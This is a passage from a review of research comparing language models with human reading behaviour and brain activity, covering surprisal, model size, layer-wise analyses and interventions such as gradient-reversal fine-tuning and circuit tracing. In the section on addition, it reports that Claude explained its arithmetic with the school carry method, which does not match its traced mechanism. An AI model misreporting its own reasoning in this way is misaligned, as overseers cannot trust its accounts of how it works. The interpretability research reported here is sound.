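Developers make language models more capable mainly by giving them more weights or more training text. Either change usually improves a model's next-word predictions, but neither reliably makes it more human-like. In An and colleagues' electrode recordings, for example, the best-matching units of GPT-2 resembled the brain more closely than those of Llama 3.1, which is five years newer and far more capable. Early in training, models get better at matching both human reading times and brain activity. With further training, the match to reading times tends to get worse and the match to brain activity levels off. Studies disagree about whether larger models match brain activity better.

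### How surprisal predicts reading times

A word's surprisal in bits is −log₂ P(word | context), so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. An extra bit should therefore add the same number of milliseconds to reading time whether surprisal rises from 1 to 2 bits or from 9 to 10.

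Psychologists used to estimate how predictable a word was by asking people to continue a sentence such as "I purchased a" and counting how many gave that word. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that this hardly works for unlikely words, since comparing two of them reliably would take many millions of participants. A language model, by contrast, gives every possible next word a probability at once.

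Researchers measure reading in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a common measure is gaze duration, the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it.

Long and rare words take longer to read in any context, and difficulty with one word often slows the reader on the next. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) therefore used a regression to predict each word's reading time from the surprisal, length and frequency of that word and the two before it. They then refitted the regression without the current word's surprisal. The language model's score is the resulting drop in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded reading times are under the regression. A higher score means that the model's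 surprisal for the current word adds more to what length, frequency and the earlier words predict.

People read predictable words faster, a well-established effect. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites earlier work in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages, and an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets in which reading time rose in proportion to surprisal. But many kinds of system could produce this effect, including ones much simpler than a transformer.

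### Why larger models fit worse

Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but the relation then reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. The tests used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read stories and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fitted these data worse than the one before.

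Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible and found that larger models led to predicted reading times that were too short for names, other nouns and adjectives. For example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability after "Elvis", but a name can still slow a reader down because it brings many associations to mind.

The regressions for larger models also predicted reading times that were too slow for some function words, such as conjunctions and verbs like "would". An invented example shows how errors on names can cause this. Suppose a name takes 50 milliseconds longer to read than some baseline, and "would" takes 20 milliseconds longer:

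| | Extra reading time | Surprisal, small model | Prediction | Surprisal, large model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50 ms | 10 bits | 50 ms | 4 bits | 35 ms |
| "would" | 20 ms | 4 bits | 20 ms | 4 bits | 35 ms |

With the small model, 5 milliseconds per bit fits both words. The large model gives them the same surprisal, so the best fit is 8.75 milliseconds per bit, which predicts too little time for the name and too much for "would".

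Oh and Linzen attribute the problem to large models' memory, which is better than any reader's. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" may never have learned, or may have forgotten, that the next word is "Tupelo", but a large model probably remembers it. They cite a study in which some training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict how people with expertise in those fields read, but too much made its predictions worse.

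A transformer also has exact access to every earlier word in its input. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, a 2024 study of repeated reading, surprisal fell almost to zero when a model received a text a second time and no longer predicted reading times. People remember a text much less exactly, but it is uncertain how much this difference matters in ordinary reading. Several studies improved a model's fit by restricting its access to earlier words, whereas *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that giving GPT-2 models more context improved the fit in nearly every comparison.

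Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a different explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They argue that reading times depend mainly on short-range statistics, such as how often a word follows the one word before it (bigram statistics) or the two words before it (trigram statistics), so a language model fits reading times worse once it learns more complex patterns.

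Their argument begins with timing. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, but the N400, a brain response that researchers link to retrieving a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. So readers must often plan their next eye movement before they have fully worked out how the previous words fit together.

Michaelov and Levy tested this with three families of models that have saved copies, called checkpoints, from different stages of training. In one family, Pythia, earlier work had found that the fit to reading times peaks after about 2 billion tokens, roughly when the models' predictions most resemble bigram and trigram statistics. Across Pythia models and checkpoints, Michaelov and Levy found that resemblance to bigrams correlated with the fit to gaze durations at 0.99 in one dataset and 0.97 in another.

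These figures compare two quantities that rise and fall together during training, so anything else that peaks at the same stage would also correlate with them. Michaelov and Levy also correlated surprisal directly with reading times without controlling for word length, although common words tend to be short, quick to read and easy to predict from bigrams. But the fit correlated less strongly with resemblance to word frequency alone, at 0.74 and 0.38, so the preceding word does seem to matter.

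The two explanations are compatible. Someone who relies on the last word or two will not predict "Tupelo", even if they know where Elvis was born. A direct test would compare readers who know a fact with readers who don't. If knowledge matters, only those who know the fact should speed up at the word that completes it.

The trend has exceptions. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* found that GPT-2 Medium consistently predicted reading times better than GPT-2 Small on OneStop, a large eye-tracking dataset released in 2025. GPT-2 Medium is still tiny, with 355 million weights, so this suggests that the best size is slightly larger but doesn't undermine the general trend. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, notes that the trend should differ between collections of text if the link between surprisal and reading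 effort depends on genre.

Larger models also match people better on some other measures. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with the words people supply to complete a sentence. Larger models' predictions were closer in meaning to people's answers, although even the best models gave those answers too little probability.

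Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) found in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* that small models' surprisal depends partly on simple association. A small model may treat a word as predictable because it is related to earlier words, even if nobody would expect it at that point in the sentence. This helps the model account for some effects on the N400, a brain response influenced by association, but makes it worse at predicting the P600, a later response that depends on expectation and not on association. A small model can therefore fit reading times well and still predict words for different reasons than a reader does.

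### Sentences that mislead the reader

Most people stumble over "The old man the boat". They read "the old man" as the subject and then find no verb, because the subject is "the old" and the verb is "man", meaning "crew". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual way to test surprisal theory on sentences that initially mislead readers. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows reading, then apply that estimate to the misleading ones. Suppose each bit adds 4 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, and the word that reveals the mistake has 5 bits more surprisal than it would in a clear version of the sentence. The theory predicts an extra delay of 20 milliseconds. If people take an extra 100 milliseconds, surprisal accounts for only a fifth of the effect.

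Oh and Schuler cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which neural language models severely underestimated how much garden-path sentences slow people down. Kuribayashi and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024) among the works that criticize surprisal for failing to account for the difficulty of complex sentences.

Oh and Linzen suggest that one reason may be that a transformer can keep several interpretations of a sentence available, so it has less to correct when the unlikely one turns out to be right. They also describe two related differences between people and models. People struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but models don't predict the large slowdown at the main verb, "ate". People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because "table" interferes with their memory of the subject, and models make this kind of mistake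 much less often.

Another possibility is that people have to go back and rebuild the sentence, which takes time regardless of how improbable the word was. In that case, even a model whose word probabilities matched people's exactly would underestimate the delay. Using a smaller model or one with less factual knowledge would not solve the problem either.

### Are the early layers more human-like?

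All the surprisals so far come from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues also calculated surprisal at earlier layers of 21 models with up to 66 billion weights. They used a method called the logit lens, which takes the activation at an inner layer and sends it straight to the output stage, skipping the layers in between. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of human data, averaged over models (log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000):

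| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze durations, newspaper text | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

In the maze task, people see two words at each step and choose the one that can continue the sentence. They have to work out how each word fits, which may be why their response times match a language model's late layers. Ordinary reading times match early and middle layers better. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model, larger models generally predicted human data at least as well as smaller ones. The researchers conclude that earlier studies had underestimated how human-like large models are.

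Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same data on which they scored it. This favours large models, which have more layers to choose from, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because typically about 80 percent of a large model's inner layers beat the best score from any last layer in its family.

There were exceptions. Larger models did worse on the maze task with stories, even at their best layer. In a test of multilingual models on 13 languages, the best layer was usually not the last, but larger models still fitted worse in several languages.

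This result partly supports Michaelov and Levy, because surprisal from earlier layers more closely resembles bigram surprisal. A large model seems to form a simple prediction, similar to a reader's, before reaching a better one. But researchers obtained the early prediction only by applying the output stage at a layer where the model normally doesn't, so larger models still have lower behavioural fidelity for reading. The early layers provide evidence about mechanism, but it is rather indirect, since a bigram table can also produce similar predictions.

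Riccio and Maturo looked at how each word's surprisal changes from layer to layer. They summarised this with a number D, which shows how deep in the network most of the change happens:

D = Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i−1</sub>| / Σ<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i−1</sub>|

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the word's surprisal after layer i, and v<sub>i</sub> is the position of that step between the bottom of the network (0) and the top (1). In a network with four layers, the steps are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Two words can end with the same surprisal and have very different values of D:

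| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled early | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Settled late | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 0.78 |

Across eight English datasets and ten models, people read words that settled late more slowly than equally surprising words that settled early. This may mean that some words need more processing in both people and models. The effect is small, about a third of what the model's uncertainty about the next word contributes, and it varied so much between datasets that the average gain was not significant. Results were more consistent when Riccio and Maturo compared D with a version calculated from shuffled layers, with the real D doing better in seven of the eight datasets.

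### What happens to the match with the brain during training

A model's match with the brain changes differently from its fit to reading times. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 checkpoints each during training on about 300 billion tokens. It compared the models with five sets of brain recordings, mostly from the language network, and tested its encoding models on new topics or stories to prevent the leakage that shuffled splits cause.

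Larger models have more numbers in each activation, which can raise a brain score by itself. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore took the same number of units from every model. They chose the units by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords, the same test used to locate the language network in a person.

The brain scores stayed close to those of untrained models for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. The models' knowledge of linguistic form followed a similar course. One test of it, BLiMP, has 67,000 sentence pairs, and a model must give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the faulty one. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and reasoning, however, kept rising after the brain scores had levelled off. Brain scores were significantly more closely related to knowledge of linguistic form than to these other abilities.

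This makes sense if the language network mainly handles linguistic form while other networks do most of the reasoning. But AlKhamissi and colleagues go further and argue that growing knowledge of form drives the match with the brain. Their data can't establish this, because any ability that improves early and then levels off would follow the brain scores closely. The brain scores also began to rise before the scores for linguistic form. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss gradual progress, since an answer counts only once the model prefers the right sentence.

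They repeated the analysis with SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights trained on far more text. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, its average score for linguistic form fell from 0.81 to 0.80, while its score for knowledge and reasoning rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Its brain score rose from 0.50 to 0.54, with a dip to 0.47 in between. These changes are too small and uneven to show that the brain score stopped rising while other abilities kept improving, so the evidence for that comes mainly from Pythia.

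AlKhamissi and colleagues also correlated the models' surprisal with self-paced reading times. Over roughly the first 2 billion tokens, the fit to reading times and the brain scores improved together. Later the fit to reading times declined, and in the larger models the two measures became negatively correlated. Further training can therefore make a model less human-like by one measure without changing it by another.

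This can happen because a surprisal is a single number that depends on the model's final prediction, whereas an encoding model can draw on any of hundreds of units. If a language model learns where Elvis was born, its surprisal for "Tupelo" falls, but its activations may still represent "Tupelo" as the name of a town, which is enough to predict much of the brain's response.

### Why studies of model size disagree

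AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reliable effect of model size on brain scores, and the average score fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. *Scale matters*, by Hong, Wang and colleagues, tested models with 82 million to 70 billion weights on the podcast recordings that Zada and colleagues released. In this study, larger models did predict brain activity better, up to about 7 billion weights, after which the scores levelled off.

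Hong and colleagues found the same trend within GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the same text. Its larger models significantly outperformed the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes. The improvement was clear in all five brain regions except the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, suspected that larger models do better simply because they give the regression more numbers. GPT-2 Small supplies 768 numbers for each word, and the largest model in their study supplies 9,216. They found that larger untrained Pythia models also predicted most of the human data better than smaller ones did. They then subtracted each untrained model's score from that of the trained model of the same size. For example, if a small model scores 0.04 before training and 0.10 after,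 training adds 0.06. If a large model scores 0.11 before and 0.12 after, training adds only 0.01, even though its final score is higher.

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the benefit of training fell significantly as models grew. It dropped to zero once models had a few billion weights in both fMRI datasets and one of the three reading datasets. Lin and colleagues conclude that language models and people may process sentences in substantially different ways.

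That conclusion is too strong for this method. An untrained model still gives each word its own random numbers, so a large one lets the regression learn which words people read slowly. Trained and untrained models could also get the same score by predicting different parts of the recordings. Putting both in one regression, as Feghhi and colleagues did with simpler inputs, would show what training adds.

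| | Brain data | Largest model | Control for size | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Five datasets, fMRI and electrodes | 6.9 billion | Equal number of language-selective units | None reliable |
| Hong and colleagues | Electrodes, one podcast | 70 billion | Activations reduced to 50 numbers | Better up to about 7 billion |
| Lin and colleagues | fMRI, stories and passages | 12 billion | Score of untrained model subtracted | Smaller benefit from training |

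The controls could explain much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to 50 numbers. Paris and Finn found that this method often misses what best predicts the brain. Hong and colleagues also took the highest score over all layers and moments for each electrode. Their smallest GPT-Neo model has 12 layers and the largest has 44, so the largest had more chances of a high score. On the other hand, selecting only units that respond more to sentences than to nonwords may leave out much of what a large model learns about a story.

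The recordings differ too, since Hong and colleagues included electrodes in auditory and motor areas, while AlKhamissi and colleagues concentrated on the language network. A long story also gives a model more context than a single sentence does. Two of AlKhamissi and colleagues' five datasets use long stories, but SmolLM2's final brain scores on them were only 0.13 and 0.05, compared with 1.05 on short passages. An average over such different scores depends largely on the datasets where models already do well, and could hide an improvement on stories. Researchers would need to apply all three controls to the same recordings to settle the matter.

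Some effects of size may be limited to very small models. Raugel and colleagues found that the brain-like order of processing was weaker in such models. This fits a pattern in which models improve up to a certain size and gain little beyond it.

### How much text does a human-like model need?

Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Young children also mostly hear speech, often simplified for them, while developers train models on written text selected for its quality.

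A model that needs far more text than a child may learn differently, even if it ends up with similar knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) therefore tested models trained on a realistic amount of text for a child, and found that they already predicted brain responses well. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, that study used two models and a single dataset. The dataset consists of short passages, and sentence length and position account for much of a model's score on it.

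AlKhamissi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their models were still no better than untrained ones after 128 million tokens. But Pythia updates its weights only about once every 2 million tokens, so after about 60 updates it had hardly begun to learn, even though it had received as much text as a child hears. A fair test would train a model repeatedly on the same 100 million words until it stopped improving.

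Pythia also fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, which is far more text than a child hears. So reducing the training text to the amount a child hears won't necessarily produce the best model of a reader. Oh and Schuler found that the larger models in their study generally predicted reading times better than some small models that other researchers had trained from scratch. A model can fit poorly because it hasn't learned what readers know or because it has learned things they don't. Oh and Linzen propose changing the models' memory as well as their training text, so that the models forget as people do.

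### What remains untested on current models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Oh and Schuler's newest models date from 2022, and the Pythia models from 2023. Hong and colleagues' largest model was Llama 2, also from 2023. Even Riccio and Maturo, writing in November 2026, used only GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with fewer than 7 billion weights. Lin and colleagues included Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, both from 2025, but Pythia was the only family in which they measured the benefit of training.

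Researchers make these choices because they need a model's probabilities and activations, and often its checkpoints, which companies rarely release for their strongest systems. As a result, nobody knows whether the fit to reading times continues to decline in today's leading models, or whether the early layers of those models still resemble a human reader.

Modern chatbots also go through much more training after they learn to predict text. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that training models to follow instructions has had opposite effects on how well they match brain data and how well they match reading behaviour. None of these studies tested how extended training on reasoning problems affects either match. AlKhamissi told the magazine Foom that as models improve, their similarity to the brain is "probably" increasing too, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it."

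## What do experiments that intervene on the mechanism show?

Studies of model size and training can show that two measures rise together, but not that one depends on the other. To test that, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes. If a language model matches a brain area because both represent word length, removing information about word length from the model should destroy the match, while removing unrelated information should leave it intact.

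Language models are well suited to experiments that intervene on the mechanism, because researchers can change a single activation or train two copies of a model that differ in only one respect. They can't do either with people, but they can change what people read or hear.

Intervening on a model gives evidence about how the model works, but this is evidence about people only if a similar change in people has a similar effect.

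### Removing word length

When people listen to stories, language models trained only on text predict activity in the early auditory cortex, where the brain first processes sound. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested whether the number of letters in each word could explain this. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents the letters could predict activity in an area that responds to the sounds.

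They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same 11 stories. For each two-second image, they counted the letters and words and measured how much word length varied. They then used ridge regression to predict a model's activations from one of these features, and kept only what the prediction missed:

R = W − Lθ

Here W contains the activations, L the feature, θ the fitted weights and R the remainder. An invented example, without the penalty on large weights, shows the effect:

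| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Activation | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Activation predicted from letters | 5.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Remainder | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Suppose a voxel's activity follows only the amount of speech, with values of 2, 3 and 4. Its correlation is 0.94 with the original activation but 0 with the remainder.

In the real data, removing the letter count lowered the match with the early auditory cortex by more than 30 percent, and removing the word count lowered it by more than 25 percent. Oota and colleagues attribute almost all of the text-based models' match with this area to such basic features. When people were reading, removing the letter count from BERT lowered its match with early visual areas by 80 to 100 percent, but lowered its match with language areas by at most 20 percent.

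Two models trained on recorded speech showed the opposite pattern. Removing basic features left much of their match with the auditory cortex intact but reduced their match with the language areas to chance. The procedure therefore doesn't weaken every match equally. The result also shows that a brain score can be misleading, since the speech models had seemed to predict the language areas fairly well before the removal.

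Mariya Toneva, one of the researchers, recalls in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that a model's ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished" when the group perturbed its knowledge of word length. Her description is roughly right for the basic text features as a group, but too strong for the letter count alone. The number of letters in two seconds of speech also depends on how fast the speaker talks, so removing the letter count also removes anything else that changes with speed.

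The intervention was also narrower than Toneva's description suggests. The researchers removed word length from activations that the language model had already computed, so the model never had to process a sentence without that information. The experiment explains why the encoding model succeeded, but it doesn't test what the language model uses word length for.

### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

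In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on stories that people had read in a scanner. One dataset came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and the other from six people reading 11 stories. The training aimed to keep the models good at predicting words while making a linear layer attached to them bad at predicting the reader's brain activity.

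For the second goal, they used a technique called gradient reversal. Normally, the attached layer would learn to predict brain activity, and the model's activations would change to make this easier. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the changes to the model, so the layer goes on learning while the activations become less and less useful to it. The formula for the total error combines both goals:

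L = 0.1 L<sub>words</sub> + 10 L<sub>brain</sub>

L<sub>words</sub> is the usual error in predicting words. L<sub>brain</sub> is minus the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over voxels. The correlation has to be squared because a layer that predicted the exact opposite of the recorded activity would have a correlation of −1, even though its activations would contain everything needed to predict that activity correctly.

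As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained a second copy of each model in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images so they no longer matched the text. They kept only pairs in which the misaligned model was significantly worse than the control at predicting brain activity but not significantly different at predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, they obtained such a pair for six of the eight participants.

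Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. In each test, they trained a small classifier on a model's activations to answer a question such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is correct English. They counted how often one model did significantly better than the other.

Overall, the controls won significantly more often than the misaligned models. The result was clearest for BERT trained on *Harry Potter*, where the controls did better in all five areas of language. For GPT-2, the difference was not quite significant on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other stories, where the training had removed less of the match. Merlin and Toneva found no significant difference in any single area, such as grammar, when they averaged over all models and datasets.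 Counting wins also does not measure the size of the loss, because a tiny but reliable difference counts as much as a large one.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs alignment with the brain to keep its linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that the training deleted useful information. A reader's brain activity depends on the words of the story, their meanings and how they fit together. To make that activity unpredictable from the model's activations, the training has to remove information about these things, and any classifier that needs the information will do worse. The control, which trained against shuffled brain images, doesn't rule this out, because those images have no systematic relation to the text and training against them need not remove any linguistic information.

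A better control would delete an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict brain activity. If the misaligned model still did worse than the control, the information it had shared with the brain would be especially important to its performance. If both models did equally badly, the amount of linguistic information deleted would explain the harm, whether or not that information helped to predict brain activity.

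In the same study, the misaligned models predicted words about as well as the controls did, although they matched the brain much less closely. This counts against the idea that the match is necessary for word prediction, the task the models were first trained on. The evidence is limited because it comes from a small amount of text. Merlin and Toneva also measured the match only at the last layer, and earlier layers may have kept more of it.

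### Training a model to match the brain better

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity more accurately, a process called brain-tuning. The brain-tuned models did significantly better on the language tests than the controls with shuffled images, in every combination of model and dataset. But the controls had gone through gradient reversal and the brain-tuned models had not, so the two differed in more than the order of the images. The original models are a more informative comparison. The brain-tuned models did better than them in most combinations, but worse in some.

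Speech models may have more to gain from training on brain recordings, because a model that represents little of a story's meaning can learn more from the brains of people who understood it. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Two of the families then predicted new recordings from language areas better. In all three, the match with these areas depended less on low-level features of speech, and the models also improved on tests of meaning. This fits the finding of Oota and colleagues that speech models matched language areas only through such low-level features.

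A high brain score is weaker evidence when the model has been brain-tuned. If researchers train a model to predict brain activity, its success at this is no more surprising than Centaur's success at predicting choices. Improvement on language tests is better evidence that the model has learned something general, because the training did not include those tests. Toneva adds that brain-tuned models also predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one person's recordings, but they could still process the stories differently from people.

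### Choosing sentences that raise or lower brain activity

A model can also help researchers intervene on people. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded brain responses in five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They fitted an encoding model that used GPT-2 XL's activations to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network to each sentence. On sentences not used for fitting, the predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

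Tuckute and colleagues then used the encoding model to predict the response to about 1.8 million other sentences. They selected the 250 with the highest predictions, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". New participants read these sentences along with ordinary ones. Three people read them in mixed order, and another four read most of them in blocks of the same type. The table shows the response compared with that to ordinary sentences:

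| Sentences chosen to | Mixed order | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| raise the response | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| lower the response | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The effects went in the predicted direction both times, although their size depended heavily on the design. The encoding model also predicted differences between individual sentences. Across the 1,500 sentences in the mixed design, its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.43, and Tuckute and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would have reached only 0.62.

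This is a harder test than predicting more sentences of the same kind. Many properties of a sentence go together in ordinary text, so an encoding model can rely on the wrong one and still score well. Searching for extreme sentences is more likely to expose the model's mistakes. Tuckute and colleagues found a limit of the model when they used it to rewrite random sentences instead of searching for existing ones. The rewritten sentences raised the response by 57 percent but failed to lower it, probably because many had turned into lists of words, unlike anything the model had been fitted to.

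The experiment shows that a model can find sentences that cause stronger or weaker responses. It does not show whether the brain produces those responses the way GPT-2 XL computes its activations. Tuckute and colleagues found that the network responds more strongly to sentences that are surprising, ungrammatical or implausible. Among the ordinary sentences, the correlation between surprisal and the response was 0.30. Choosing sentences only for very high or very low surprisal might therefore have produced similar effects. Testing these sentences alongside those chosen by the encoding model would show how much the full set of activations adds.

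### Turning an encoding model into a testable explanation

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, developed a way to find out what a brain area responds to, which the weights of an encoding model don't show. They fitted encoding models to 20 hours of brain recordings from each of three people. For a given voxel, they found the short phrases for which the model predicted the strongest response, and had a language model summarise what the phrases had in common, such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's summary, and the same three people read the stories in the scanner.

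The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others, and about half would have done so by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

They also used the method to distinguish between three brain areas that respond to descriptions of places. For each area, they looked for a topic that should activate it but not the other two, and this worked for two of the areas. Names of locations selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex and, more surprisingly, unappetising foods did the same for the parahippocampal place area. The topic for the third area was spatial positions and directions, but it activated all three.

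Here researchers use the language model to generate hypotheses, which they then test in people. If paragraphs about food raise a voxel's activity, that result holds whether or not the model that suggested it works like a brain. Antonello and colleagues also point out that a successful explanation may be partial, because other topics could activate the same voxel.

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) simulates interventions on the brain using CorText, a system that produces text from fMRI recordings. The researchers artificially increased the recorded activity of areas that respond to faces, and larger increases changed the text more. This shows how CorText uses the recordings, but only stimulating a real brain could show what those areas cause a person to see or say.

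### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The most detailed interventions are inside language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. Researchers broke its activations into features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

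When Claude adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Claude doesn't look up the whole sum in a table, and the traced paths contain no separate carried 1.

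However, when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried. This explanation matches human behaviour but misdescribes Claude's own mechanism. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

An intervention supports the account of the last digit. Anthropic reports in its Transformer Circuits Thread that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one, Claude has to give the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is the change in the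 last digit that their account predicts.

A question about geography gave a similar result. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the intermediate step affects the answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the method used in these experiments captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools and not from Claude. People needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

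Comparing Claude with people is harder still, because people have more than one way to add. Someone who uses the school method on paper, writing down the carried 1, might work out 36 + 59 in their head by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. Or they might estimate the answer and then work out the last digit, which would be closer to what Claude does. Asking people which method they used is not a reliable way to find out, because their accounts of their own thinking can be wrong, just as Claude can give a fluent account of a method it did not use.

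Errors could be more informative. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59. Claude's method could produce the same error if its estimate were about ten too low, since 85 also ends in 5. But if the estimate were too high, it could produce 105, which a pupil would never get by forgetting to carry. Researchers could weaken the estimating features in a model and compare its errors with those people make when they add in their heads under time pressure. Anthropic compared Claude's method only with the one taught at school, so its experiments establish a mechanism in the model but don't show whether that mechanism resembles human arithmetic.

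### Induction heads and human memory

Some researchers start with a known component of a model and look for its counterpart in people. One such component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text mentions "Elvis Presley" and later repeats "Elvis", an induction head makes "Presley" more likely to come next. Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its input without changing its weights.

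*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares induction heads with the way people recall lists. After remembering one word, people tend to remember one of its neighbours next, most often the word that followed it. Psychologists measure this by calculating how likely people are to make jumps of each distance and direction. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small a random series of tokens twice and measured how strongly the induction heads attended to tokens at each distance from the current token's earlier occurrence. The pattern of attention resembled the pattern of human recall.

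The resemblance is specific enough to suggest the hypothesis that both systems use one item to retrieve its neighbours. But different mechanisms can produce similar curves, and people lack a transformer's exact access to earlier items. We would also expect a component that predicts the next token to prefer the following item.

Researchers have also drawn a parallel between transformers and working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. According to one theory, circuits that connect the frontal cortex with the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, act as gates. An input gate controls what enters memory, and an output gate controls which stored item a person uses. *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models* (Pavlick, 2024) describes work by Traylor and colleagues, who trained transformers on a task that requires this kind of control. At each step, the network has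 to store or ignore a symbol and compare it with one stored earlier. Only the networks that learned to use gates succeeded, and they did the task perfectly.

This shows that a transformer can learn such a mechanism when a task demands it. The networks were trained for that task, so the result doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text does the same. They were also compared with a theory of how the circuits in the human brain work, not with a record of a brain performing the same operations.

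### What a shared circuit would have to show

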